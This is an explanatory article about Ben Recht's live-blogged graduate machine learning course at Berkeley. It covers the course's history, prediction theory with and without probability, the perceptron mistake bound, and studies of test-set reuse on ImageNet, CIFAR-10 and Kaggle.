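# Ben Recht's live-blogged graduate machine learning course on arg min

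## The Berkeley course, the blog and its readers

Ben Recht is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, and writes arg min, a blog about machine learning, statistics and academic science. In machine learning, a computer builds a prediction rule from recorded examples instead of following one written by a person. In fall 2025, Recht taught CS 281A, Berkeley's graduate machine learning course, and blogged about it under the title *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. He calls a series like this, written lecture by lecture while the course is running, a live blog.

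A graduate course in machine learning usually relies on probability. It assumes that a random process produces the data, then proves that a rule that did well on old data will probably do well on new data. Recht teaches this material but openly doubts parts of it. Despite a long history as a machine learning researcher, Recht (2026) admits in *Predictive Models Are Never Clean* to struggling to justify random models of where data come from.

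Some of the doubt has roots in Recht's own research. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, he, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition dataset, to see whether researchers had spent years tuning their systems to the old one. The title of *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), written with Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio, Moritz Hardt and Oriol Vinyals, suggests its critical view of existing theory. In September 2025, early in the semester, Recht released *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, a paper on which decisions should be left to machines and which to people.

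### How the live blog works

The name arg min is mathematical shorthand for the input at which a function takes its smallest value, and much of machine learning is a search for such an input. Recht first ran the blog on GitHub, a site for hosting code, and later moved it to Substack, a newsletter platform that sends posts by email and also publishes them on the web, where readers can comment. The Substack site has a tab for lecture blogging, and each course has an index page.

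Posts from Recht's later seminars show the format most clearly. A post opens with a note in italics that gives the class number and links to the syllabus and past posts. It can appear as soon as the day after the lecture, as with *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, which covers a twelfth class and reports how the students had reacted the day before. One lecture can also fill several posts. *Arbitrary Geometry* (April 2026), which the feed Theory of Computing Report copied in full, is the third on the same lecture. In August 2026, Recht (2026) promised readers their "regular installment of live lecture blogs" in *Fall Semester Announcements* and said he would try to keep all the course material public for people outside Berkeley.

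Recht regards the blog as a public store of first drafts, which affects how far readers can rely on a post. A lecture post records the argument he made that week. If the argument depends on an experiment, the numbers and method are usually in a paper. At the end of 2026, Recht wrote in *Beyond the Forecast* (2026) that he still planned to turn that semester's posts into a self-contained set of notes "at some point".

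Recht live-blogged the graduate machine learning course in both 2023 and 2025. The two series very probably had the same title, since the web address of the 2025 index ends in a three-digit number of the kind Substack adds when a publication has already used a name. A quotation from "the *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* blog" without a year could therefore come from either series.

Recht also wrote course notes for CS 281A, *Rudiments of Prediction*. They are on *Literature*, the reading list for a seminar on the philosophy of machine learning at the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS), with the comment that they show "how you can talk about prediction without talking about probability". The list has two more of Recht's posts from 2025. One is *The adaptivity paradox*, on why researchers who keep reusing the same test data do not seem to fool themselves as badly as theory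 suggests. In the other, *Reshelving generalization*, Recht is pessimistic about the theory of why learned rules carry over to new cases.

The machine learning course also covered online learning, as Recht reminds readers in *Arbitrary Geometry*. In online learning, a program makes one prediction at a time, finds out whether it was right, and may change its rule before the next. Recht likes to teach it because mathematicians can prove guarantees without using probability, and the usual probabilistic guarantees follow once they assume the data are random.

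Recht has also blogged other classes in this way, including the seminars "Feedback, Learning, and Adaptation" and "Forecasting: A Critical Retrospective", both in 2026, and a course by the psychologist Paul Meehl. *Beyond the Forecast* discusses what Recht calls metrical determinism, the idea that once people have decided what to predict and how to score the predictions, the winning method is more or less fixed, so the choices that matter come earlier. In a footnote, Recht calls this the central theme of all his other classes.

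### The textbook, and the course before it

The series shares its title with a textbook, Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), which is free to read online under a licence that allows copying but not sale or altered versions. The book is subtitled *A story about machine learning*, and its title gives the order of that story, in which patterns in data support predictions and predictions support actions. The book opens with the ambitions of the twentieth century and pattern classification, then covers the fundamentals of prediction, supervised learning, optimization, generalization and datasets. The last part covers causality and reinforcement learning, where the problem is to predict what will happen if somebody acts.

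Hardt and Recht's book introduces prediction through probability, treating each case as a random draw from a population. The 2025 notes, *Rudiments of Prediction*, are an attempt to cover as much as possible before introducing probability. The two texts present much of the same technical material but justify it differently.

Recht had been changing CS 281A since he first taught it in 2014. A student who took it that semester described it in detail in *Review of Statistical Learning Theory (CS 281A) at Berkeley*. Over a hundred people came at the start, more than the largest room in the electrical engineering building could hold. As the student understood it, the course had previously been almost entirely about graphical models, which are diagrams that show which uncertain quantities depend on which others, together with methods for calculating probabilities from them. Recht cut these to about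 four lectures, and the class never reached the junction tree algorithm, a standard method for calculating these probabilities exactly.

The lectures this freed up covered hypothesis testing, detection theory and other topics. Detection theory is the study of how to decide from a noisy measurement whether a signal is present. Recht told the student about disliking graphical models and the EM algorithm, a common way to fit a model when some of its quantities are unobserved. The student reasonably guessed that this was the reason for the change.

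The change was substantive, because a graphical model describes how data might have come about, while detection theory is the study of which decision rule best trades off two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. One of its basic results, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the rule that catches the most real signals for a given rate of false alarms. The student lists "Neyman-Pearson" among the terms that the live captions in the lecture hall failed to transcribe, and the lemma also appears in the textbook's chapter on the fundamentals of prediction. So the course already dealt with decisions and their errors nine years before the first live blog.

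The course was also hard work, with five problem sets that the student estimated at fifteen to twenty hours each, a 25.5-hour take-home midterm with the internet allowed, and a final project. In lectures, Recht alternated between explaining an idea in general terms and writing out mathematics on the blackboard. The students asked a lot of questions for such a large class.

### The basic terms in one example

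Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be back within thirty days of going home. It has records on ten past patients, invented for the purpose:

| Patient | Admissions in the previous year | Back within 30 days? | Set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | no | training |
| 2 | 0 | yes | training |
| 3 | 1 | no | training |
| 4 | 2 | yes | training |
| 5 | 3 | yes | training |
| 6 | 4 | yes | training |
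| 7 | 0 | no | test |
| 8 | 1 | yes | test |
| 9 | 3 | yes | test |
| 10 | 5 | yes | test |

The number of earlier admissions is a feature, something the hospital knows when it makes the prediction. The label is whether the patient came back. Supervised learning means building a rule that predicts the label from the features, using examples whose labels are known. The hospital builds its rule on patients 1 to 6, the training set, and holds back patients 7 to 10, the test set, to score the finished rule.

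Take rules of the form "predict a return if the patient had at least *k* admissions". To choose *k* the hospital needs a loss, a number that says how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. The simplest is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. With *k* = 2 the rule goes wrong only on patient 2, so its average loss on the training set is 1/6. With *k* = 1 it misjudges patients 2 and 3, and with *k* = 3 patients 2 and 4, which in both cases makes 2/6. No other value of *k* does better than that. Picking the rule with the lowest average loss on the examples at hand is empirical risk minimization, and in symbols the name of the blog appears:

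*k̂* = arg min over *k* of (1/*n*) Σ loss(*f*ₖ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of training examples (six), *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the feature and label of patient *i*, and *f*ₖ is the rule with threshold *k*.

On the test set, the chosen rule gets patient 8 wrong and the other three right, an average loss of 1/4. A rule's generalization is how well it performs on examples other than those used to build it. The test score is evidence of this because nobody looked at patients 7 to 10 when choosing *k*. Suppose an analyst instead tries every threshold on the test set. The threshold *k* = 1 gets all four patients right, so the analyst can report a loss of zero, even though that rule gets two of the other six patients wrong. This is a small example of adaptive overfitting, in which the score is too good because the analyst used the test set to choose the rule.

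The usual argument for applying a test score to future patients also requires the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, that all examples, past and future, are independent random draws from one fixed population. If it holds, the average loss on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on everybody else, and we can also calculate the margin of error. With a loss of 1/4, the standard error is about 0.22 for four patients, which makes the score nearly useless, and about 0.004 for ten thousand.

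The i.i.d. assumption could easily fail in a hospital. One person may be in the files three times, so the records are not independent. The hospital may open a follow-up clinic, so next year's patients no longer resemble last year's. Or nurses may call the patients the rule picks out, and some of them then stay well because of the call. In *Arbitrary Geometry*, Recht introduces the assumption late, as something a mathematician declares after proving a result that holds for any sequence of data.

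### Who reads it, and for what

Little is recorded about how people used the 2025 lectures. The clearest example of their use in teaching is the Stuttgart seminar. The main part of its reading list includes three of Recht's academic publications: the ImageNet paper, the paper with Zhang and colleagues, and a 2024 article on reproducibility. HLRS lists the lecture blog, the course notes and the two posts from 2025 under a heading where it tells students "you don't need to read this". Directly below *The adaptivity paradox*, it lists a 2019 meta-analysis of overfitting by Roelofs, Shankar, Recht and others, which it calls "the scientific take" on the same question. In this seminar, at least, the posts serve as an optional introduction to the papers.

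Other responses concern Recht's other writing rather than the course. NYU's *Course Content* page for a machine learning class lists the textbook as optional reading, alongside standard works such as *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. A blog post called *train test split* (2025) discusses Recht's argument that held-out test data work surprisingly well for comparing models, and contrasts it with the common advice to use a test set only once. The post dates from February 2025, months before the fall lectures, and discusses something Recht wrote in 2023 and the ImageNet paper behind it. Slides for a *2026 ICML Tutorial*, given at one of the field's main conferences, quote Recht as "skeptical that optimization theory helps us do anything", alongside several other researchers' views on the matter. The quotation is evidence of Recht's reputation for scepticism, but it has no evident connection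 with CS 281A.

The feed that copied *Arbitrary Geometry* collects blogs on theoretical computer science, so some of the posts reach specialists who may never visit arg min. Not every post has comments, but those that appear can also be at a specialist's level. Johan Ugander, who researches social networks, left a long comment on *Beyond the Forecast*. Ugander connects metrical determinism with "wicked problems", which nobody can state cleanly before starting to solve them, and contrasts them with a 1957 operations research textbook that treats stating a problem and solving it as separate phases. Ugander then discusses Recht's papers and posts on generalization, and argues that much of modern machine learning has made progress by giving up that separation. In the same post, Recht thanks readers for their feedback and "pointers to new readings".

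## Prediction, and how far it needs probability

Ten numbers are enough to show how a theory of prediction can start without probability, as Recht's notes *Rudiments of Prediction* do. Suppose that seven of ten past outcomes were 1 and three were 0, and that a forecaster has to give the same guess for all ten. If the score is the number of errors, the best guess is 1, which is wrong three times. If the score is the average squared error, the guess can be any number *p*, and it scores

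0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)²

The lowest possible value is 0.21, at *p* = 0.7. Suppose guesses must again be 0 or 1, but a wrong guess of 1 now carries five times the penalty of a wrong guess of 0. Guessing 1 throughout gives a total penalty of 15 and guessing 0 gives 7, so the best guess is 0. This is the simplest form of metrical determinism, since changing the scoring rule changed the best guess for the same ten outcomes.

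The 0.7 is only the fraction of ones among the ten outcomes, though it looks like a probability. Nobody had to assume that chance produced those outcomes. *Every Day You See One More Card* (Recht, 2026) makes the same point with the life table of the astronomer Edmond Halley. People aged 25 made up 1.668% of the population and people aged 26 made up 1.647%, so Halley put the odds that a 25-year-old would live to 26 at about 80 to 1. He used odds because they were a convenient way to price annuities, and he did not have to believe that people's deaths were random. He did have to assume that births and death rates had been fairly steady, because the calculation compares two groups of people alive at the same time.

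In the same post, Recht notes that numerical forecasts are suboptimal if they break the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, which add up to 1.2. The two squared errors total 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it stays dry. Subtracting 0.1 from each forecast lowers the totals to 0.32 and 0.72, so the corrected pair does better in both cases. A forecaster who cares only about the score will therefore choose numbers that add up to 1. But this depends on the score, and Recht concedes that the usual metrics "beg the question". With absolute instead of squared error, the best constant guess for the ten outcomes is 1, even though three of them were 0.

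### Features and empirical risk minimization

A forecaster usually knows something about each case. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, handles this by sorting the cases into groups with identical features. Let *N* be the number of cases, *n*ₓ the number with features *x*, and *q*ₓ the fraction of those whose outcome was 1. If everyone in a group must get the same prediction *p*(*x*), the average score is

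Σₓ (*n*ₓ/*N*) [ *q*ₓ S(*p*(*x*), 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) S(*p*(*x*), 0) ]

where S(*p*, *y*) is the score for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*, and lower is better. The forecaster can minimize each group's term separately, and needs to know only the rate *q*ₓ and the scoring rule. With squared error, the best prediction is *q*ₓ itself.

Suppose six of the ten cases share a feature and five of those six were 1, while the other four split evenly. Predicting 5/6 for the larger group and 1/2 for the smaller one lowers the average squared error from 0.21 to about 0.18. If we count errors instead, the feature doesn't help, because the best guesses still make three errors, one in the larger group and two in the smaller. So whether information is worth collecting also depends on the score.

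Sorting cases into groups soon stops working as features are added, because twenty yes-or-no features already make over a million groups, most with no past cases. In practice, people choose from a restricted set of rules that carry over from one group to another, such as weighting each feature and adding up the results. Empirical risk minimization is the same calculation as before, limited to such a set. Recht traces the reasoning to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 work on decisions.

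All of this concerns cases whose outcomes are already known. For new cases, Recht suggests using the old rates as "a reasonable guess", without deriving this from a deeper principle. The guess often fails. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because the predictions become less accurate, whereas a medical risk score may stay in use for decades even though it loses its accuracy within years.

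Finding the best rule in a large set is also computationally hard, and optimization theory studies how quickly different methods do it. Recht doubts that the theory helps practitioners much, and the *2026 ICML Tutorial* lists some results that support his doubt. In a 2020 benchmark, newer methods did not consistently beat Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. In one track of a 2024 competition, the only entry to beat a variant of Adam was that same variant with different step sizes. Researchers in 2025 found that the speedups from newer methods were smaller than their inventors had claimed, and shrank as models grew. These results count against new algorithms more than against the theory, since optimization theorists closely study how to choose step sizes.

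### The perceptron

The perceptron, a learning algorithm from 1958, has a guarantee that doesn't involve probability. Each example is a list of numbers *x* with a label *y*, either +1 or −1. The algorithm keeps a list of weights *w*, all starting at zero. It multiplies each number in *x* by its weight, adds up the results to get *w*·*x*, and predicts the sign of the total. It changes the weights only after a mistake, adding *x* to them if the label was +1 and subtracting *x* if the label was −1.

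Let *D* be the length of the longest *x*. Suppose some flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes, and no example lies closer to it than γ, the margin. Then the perceptron makes at most (*D*/γ)² mistakes, a theorem that the course notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) credit to Novikoff in 1962. If *D* = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 100 mistakes, regardless of the number or order of the examples.

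The proof bounds the length of *w* from below and above. Let *u* be the vector of length one at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the +1 side. Each mistake adds at least γ to *w*·*u*, so after *m* mistakes *w* has length at least *m*γ. A mistake can happen only if *w* was pointing the wrong way for that example (or was at right angles to it), so the correction adds at most *D*² to the squared length of *w*. After *m* mistakes the length is therefore at most *D*√*m*. Together, the two bounds give *m*γ ≤ *D*√*m*, so *m* ≤ (*D*/γ)².

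Without the margin there is no such limit. An adversary could wait for each prediction and then announce the opposite label, making the learner wrong every time. Topics in Learning Theory's *The No-Free-Lunch Theorem* (2026) starts from this problem and works towards the perceptron as an example of what learners can do given some structure. Anyone can compute the margin of the records they already have, but they can only assume that future cases will respect it. The perceptron's guarantee depends on that assumption as much as other guarantees depend on random sampling.

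### Where randomness enters

The mistake bound limits the total number of mistakes, but they could all come at the end, so we can't tell from it how likely the current rule is to be wrong on the next example. For that, Hardt and Recht use another argument in their textbook. According to *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (Raginsky and Recht, 2026), Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published this argument in Russian in 1974.

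Suppose we run the perceptron repeatedly over 10,000 examples with *D* = 1 and γ = 0.1 until it gets through the whole list without a mistake. It makes at most 100 mistakes along the way, so at most 100 of the examples ever change the weights. Removing any one of the other examples doesn't change the run, so the finished rule still gets the removed example right. If we leave out each of the 10,000 examples in turn and train on the rest, the rule therefore gets the missing one wrong at most 100 times, or 1% of the time.

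That result is about a fixed list of examples. Probability enters only when we assume that the new example and the 9,999 old ones were drawn independently from the same population. Each of the 10,000 was then equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of an error on the new example is at most 1%. With *n* old examples, the limit is (*D*/γ)²/(*n* + 1).

The argument requires only that every ordering of the examples be equally likely, which is weaker than the full i.i.d. assumption. An analyst can make that true by shuffling a pile of records and setting one aside. The 1% then holds without assuming that the records came from a larger population, but it applies only to records in the pile, not to a patient who arrives next year.

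### The case against the usual theory

In their 2026 paper, Recht and Maxim Raginsky of the University of Illinois give reasons for the kind of pessimism Recht had voiced in *Reshelving generalization*.

Raginsky and Recht object that nobody can verify the i.i.d. assumption, even in principle. A hospital has a list of patients, but the distribution they are assumed to be drawn from is a theoretical construct. An analyst can detect some violations, but finding none in old records does not show that the assumption holds, especially for future patients.

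They also think the assumption has muddled the way researchers talk. Researchers call unfamiliar data "out-of-distribution" when a model does badly on it, and credit the model with "domain adaptation" or "transfer learning" when it does well. Unless somebody can say beforehand where the distribution ends, these terms can be applied to any result without explaining it.

Another complaint is that the theorems are often of little use even if their premises are true. In a classic approach called uniform convergence, theorists work out how many random examples it takes for the average loss on the sample to be within ε of the population average, for every rule in a set at once. For yes-or-no rules, the answer depends on the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of examples that rules in the set can label in every possible way. Waknine (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, shows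 that the sharp worst-case number is of order *d*/ε². For *d* = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 4,000 examples, up to a constant factor.

A large neural network can have a VC dimension far above the number of training examples, which leaves no useful guarantee. Recht's paper with Zhang and others showed that standard networks could fit randomly assigned labels. The rules a network can learn therefore include some that memorize noise, and no guarantee that covers all of them can be tight. In *A New Lens on Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021), Sedghi and Nakkiran called most existing theories "both vacuous and non-predictive" for modern deep networks in realistic settings.

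This is a serious problem for uniform convergence, but it does not show that assuming a population is wrong. A theorist could keep that assumption and look for guarantees about only the rule that training finds. Work on uniform convergence has also continued. In October 2026, Waknine settled how many examples uniform convergence requires for rules with numerical outputs. Earlier results had achieved either the best sample size or the best approximation scale, but not both.

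### Geometry first, probability afterwards

Raginsky and Recht propose to compare two finite datasets directly, one that the analyst has already seen and one that comes later. They look for inequalities of the form

loss on new data ≤ loss on old data + dissimilarity of the two datasets

and prove versions of this for particular methods. One version is for rules that fit the old data perfectly with the smallest possible weights. Their squared error on the new data is at most the product of two numbers. One measures how far the new inputs reach in directions that the old ones did not cover. The other is how much the squared length of the weights would have to grow to fit the new data as well.

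Suppose the only old case has features (1, 0) and outcome 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (1, 0), so the rule predicts 0.6 for a new case with features (0.6, 0.8). If the true outcome is 1, the squared error is 0.16. Fitting both cases would take the weights (1, 0.5), which raises the squared length of the weights from 1 to 1.25. The new input is 0.8 away from the line through the old one, and multiplying the square of that distance, 0.64, by the increase in squared length, 0.25, also gives 0.16. Liang and Recht showed in 2023 that this equality always holds for a single new case in this setting.

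Raginsky and Recht bring in randomness only at this point. Suppose no input is longer than *R*, some weights of length *B* fit every case, and the examples are i.i.d. As examples come in, the squared length of the fitted weights can rise but never exceeds *B*². It therefore cannot keep rising by much, and the expected error, averaged over the first *n* stages, is at most *R*²*B*²/*n*. For *R* = 1 and *B* = 10, this bound is 0.01 squared units after 10,000 examples.

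The paper has a similar result for support vector machines, classifiers that leave the widest possible margin between the classes. The result holds for any separable dataset, without assuming the data were drawn at random. When Raginsky and Recht add the i.i.d. assumption, their error rate matches the best that any method can guarantee for the problem, so at least here they lose nothing by leaving probability until the end. The ingredients are mostly old, and Raginsky and Recht trace the bound for perfect fits back to the 1950s.

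Some important probabilistic bounds have no straightforward translation into this approach, including PAC-Bayes bounds and those that exploit the symmetry of random samples. The cleanest results are for linear rules and convex problems, although there are others for models that behave well only near their best fit. A more basic difficulty is that the bound for perfect fits can't be calculated without the new outcomes. If the true outcome in the small example had been −1, fitting both cases would have required the weights (1, −2), and both the bound and the error would have been 2.56. The inequality is correct either way, but nobody could have used it beforehand to tell whether the error would be 0.16 or 2.56.

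### What a population is good for

Learning theorists have a good reply. Tang (2026), in *Machine Learning*, contrasts ordinary programs, which programmers can prove correct for all inputs, with programs produced by training. Tang asks whether we can say anything about a trained program's loss outside the training set, and what we would have to assume. Without a population, or something that serves the same purpose, we can't justify any claim about new data from old data. Assuming a population also lets theorists say in advance how many examples to collect.

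Raginsky and Recht accept the central point, writing that any claim about new data needs "some inductive assumptions", so the disagreement is smaller than Recht's tone on the blog might suggest. Both sides need a link between old cases and new ones. Recht wants to state it openly at the end, as a belief that the future will be like the past, while most theorists build it in at the start as a distribution. Recht's order seems better for teaching, since students can see which results are arithmetic and which depend on the belief. The theorists' approach is better for planning a study, because believing that the future will be like the past doesn't help anyone decide whether to collect four hundred records or forty thousand.

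In the hospital, the geometric view at least suggests a check that staff can make on the day new patients arrive, which is to compare their features with those of old patients. Under either approach, staff can't know in advance whether the outcomes will follow the old pattern.

### Breiman's two cultures

In a 2001 paper, Leo Breiman described two cultures in statistics, one that assumes a particular random model produced the data and one that uses algorithms and treats the mechanism as unknown. He thought that statisticians' almost exclusive commitment to random models had led to "irrelevant theory" and "questionable conclusions". Recht returned to the paper with the forecasting seminar in October 2026, in *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, and read it as mainly about prediction. Breiman's consulting clients had mostly wanted forecasts, such as the next day's ozone level or the class of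 a submarine from its sonar returns. Many people at the time expected a model built on expert knowledge to predict better as well as explain more, whereas Recht's students took it for granted that a neural network would predict better.

Recht sides with Breiman, but also tries to explain what the modelers wanted. Besides predictions, they want a model to show how the parts of a system fit together, so that they can work out how it might behave in circumstances that are not in the records. Recht doubts that the weights of a trained network can provide this understanding, and compares studying them to trying to understand a book from the bits in its zip file. Most of what people would like to interpret is in the data and the objective the network was trained to optimize.

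Breiman's complaint is narrower than Recht's. Learning theorists routinely treat the mechanism as unknown and still assume independent draws from an unknown distribution, so a statistician could accept Breiman's whole warning and reject Recht's objection to populations. The modelers' best argument concerns changed circumstances, where the i.i.d. assumption fails and so does Recht's simpler belief that the future will be like the past. Recht answers that better understanding then has to come from new data, and that the quick way to get them is to intervene and see what happens.

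## Evaluation by held-out data

No theory can predict how well a hospital's rule will work next year, so people who build such rules mostly test them on held-out records. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives a recipe that puts no limits on how they build the rule: "Anything goes on the training set." Careful analysts also set aside a third batch of records, the validation set, to compare versions of a rule, so that they need the test set only once, at the end.

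Researchers often ignore that last precaution on public benchmarks. For years they have scored models on the same few test sets, read each other's results and adjusted their next models accordingly. According to textbooks, this inflates the scores. In his post *The adaptivity paradox*, Recht asks why it seems to have done so little harm.

### The worst case for a reused test set

Suppose a test set has *n* = 10,000 examples, all independent draws from one population, and a researcher fixes a single model before looking at any of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, then puts the measured accuracy within

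√( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

of the true accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that is about 1.4 percentage points. For *k* models, all fixed in advance, we divide δ by *k* to keep the risk of even one misleading score at 5%. The margin for a thousand models is then about 2.3 points, and for a million it is still only about 3.0, because *k* sits inside a logarithm.

This calculation no longer holds once researchers use earlier scores to choose later models. The second model can depend on the first model's score, the third on the first two scores, and so on. A guarantee has to cover every model that might have been chosen, and the number of those grows exponentially with *k*. The logarithm of that number is proportional to *k*, so the margin is of order √(*k*/*n*). For a thousand models, the margin is about 32 points, which is too wide to be useful.

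A competitor determined to cheat can produce errors of this size without knowing anything about the task. On a yes-or-no task, the competitor submits a thousand sets of coin-flip answers, reverses every set that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote on each example. After the reversals, each set is right on about 50.4% of the test examples, and the majority vote on about 60%. On new examples, the majority vote would be right half the time.

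Honest analysts can fool themselves in a similar way. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of Freedman's paradox, in which a researcher has data on blood pressure and hundreds of foods. The researcher keeps the foods that happen to correlate with blood pressure, fits a model to them and runs a standard significance test on the same data. The result can look convincing even if no food has any effect, because the test doesn't account for the selection. *The reusable holdout* proposed a mechanism that lets analysts check many such choices against a holdout while limiting what they learn from it.

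### New test sets for old benchmarks

The direct way to find out whether a field has overfitted to a benchmark is to make a new test set and score the old models on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for two image benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 models sort tiny pictures into ten classes, and ImageNet models sort larger photographs into a thousand.

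The team copied the original procedures as closely as it could. For CIFAR-10, it drew new pictures from the original source, a collection called Tiny Images. Paid students had labeled the original pictures, and two of the project's graduate students labeled the new ones using the same instructions. For ImageNet, the team drew pictures from the original source, the photo site Flickr, keeping to uploads from about the same period. It hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label them, as the benchmark's creators had. The new test sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The team then ran a decade's worth of models on them.

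Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed:

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
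| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Sampling error explains only about one point of this drop. The rest could be an adaptivity gap, meaning researchers had tuned their models to the old test images, or a distribution gap, meaning the new images differed systematically from the old ones. Nobody can tell these apart from a single model's results. But newer models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so they should have lost the most accuracy if adaptivity were the cause.

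The better models, which were mostly newer, tended to lose less accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a model's accuracy on the new images is roughly 1.69 times its accuracy on the old ones, minus 72.7 points. Two models that scored 90% and 95% on the old images would therefore score about 79% and 88% on the new ones, so the better model's lead grows. On ImageNet the multiplier is 1.11. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models scored almost exactly what they had on the old ImageNet images.

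This is strong evidence against an adaptivity gap that grew over the years. It is weaker evidence against a gap of the same size for every model, because such a gap would not have changed the order of the models or the multiplier. However, it is hard to see why a 2012 model and a 2018 model would have gained equally from reusing the test set.

### Kaggle, and a deliberate violation

Roelofs, Shankar, Recht and others acknowledged in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) that two benchmarks from one area of the field are narrow evidence. They therefore studied machine learning competitions on Kaggle, which divides each test set into a public and a private part. Entrants can submit repeatedly and see their public scores throughout the competition, while the private part is used only for the final ranking. If entrants had overfitted to the public part, their scores should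 drop on the private one. The team found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred competitions held over several years.

The two studies make up for each other's weaknesses fairly well. Kaggle usually takes both parts of a test set from the same source, so differences between the parts, such as harder images, can't easily mask or mimic the effect of reuse. But competitions last only months, and entrants have a reason for restraint because they know a hidden score will decide who wins. By contrast, in most ImageNet papers, researchers developed and tested their models on the same images.

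In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), van Gemert deliberately broke the textbook rule against using test data to choose hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the size of a training step, that a person chooses before training. Van Gemert chose them by test score on CIFAR-10, a small synthetic dataset called MNIST-1D and three language tasks. This raised the scores measurably, but often only slightly compared with other sources of noise. In many cases the procedure picked the same model that a separate validation set would have picked, and the rankings stayed essentially the same.

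A simulation in the blog post *train test split* looks less reassuring. It used an invented prediction task with 400 training and 100 test examples, tried 24 settings of a standard method, and reported the best test score, as the leader on a benchmark would. In one run, the best setting scored 93% on the test set and 91% on 10,000 new examples. Over 600 runs, the best test score overstated accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average, and by two points or more in 43% of runs.

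The exaggeration is real, but the test set has only 100 examples. At that size, the standard error of a score around 91% is almost three percentage points, so the best of 24 scores will tend to be a lucky one. With 10,000 examples, the standard error would be a tenth as large, and the exaggeration should shrink roughly in proportion. The 24 settings were also fixed in advance, so the mild logarithmic margin applies to them, and the simulation doesn't test the adaptive case.

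Recht distinguishes adaptive overfitting from statistical overfitting, which comes from having a finite test set, and from contextual overfitting, where the new data differ from the old. The post's author expects him to object to calling the simulation adaptive overfitting, perhaps because the 24 models would keep their order. That objection works only for models whose true accuracies differ by more than the noise, and with 100 examples many of them probably don't.

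### Why reuse does so little harm

One explanation is that the worst case occurs only when someone deliberately searches for it. The coin-flipper learns about the test set only from the scores. Researchers mostly submit models they expect to work for other reasons, and use the score to check.

Another is that a benchmark needs to do less than the theory assumes. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) contrasts this with a harder problem, in which an analyst wants valid answers to arbitrary questions about *n* examples and may choose each question after seeing the previous answers. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can keep those answers valid for more than about *n*² questions. Avrim Blum and Hardt asked only for the best model so far, which allows much better guarantees. In their "ladder", the organizers announce a new score only if it beats the record by a set amount. Most submissions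 then reveal almost nothing, so the number of possible histories stays small. *The ladder mechanism for ML competitions* presents this as a way around the exponential growth in the worst case. Few benchmarks use a ladder, but academic publishing may work like a rough one, since researchers seldom build on a model that failed to beat the record.

Recht, Horia Mania, John Miller, Schmidt and Hardt offered a third explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). They found that the predictions of ImageNet models agree far more than the models' accuracies would imply, and proved that such agreement limits overfitting. Testing a thousand nearly identical models on the same data therefore carries much less risk of overfitting than testing a thousand unrelated ones.

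Similarity between models also helps explain why their rankings persist. Suppose two models get 80% and 81% of 10,000 examples right. If their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on about 31% of the examples, and the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.56 points. The one-point lead would be less than two standard errors. If exactly one of them is right on only 5% of the examples, the standard error falls to about 0.22 points, and the same lead is more than four standard errors.

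Of the three explanations, similarity is the one Recht has done most to support, and data support it. It can't be a general guarantee, because a competitor could submit coin flips, which disagree with each other half the time. Recht doesn't seem to regard the matter as closed either. In *Metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) complained that many people around machine learning would rather develop more statistical tests than understand "why exactly this practice works so well".

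### Frictionless reproducibility

The practice he meant, which the statistician David Donoho calls frictionless reproducibility, includes more than the test set. Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) lists three ingredients: shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun, and challenge problems with a defined task and a score. Shared data and code allow only exploratory analysis until there is a task. Researchers can then take the best existing program, change something and quickly see whether the score improves. Donoho describes the result as an exchange where people contribute data, code and results and take away other people's.

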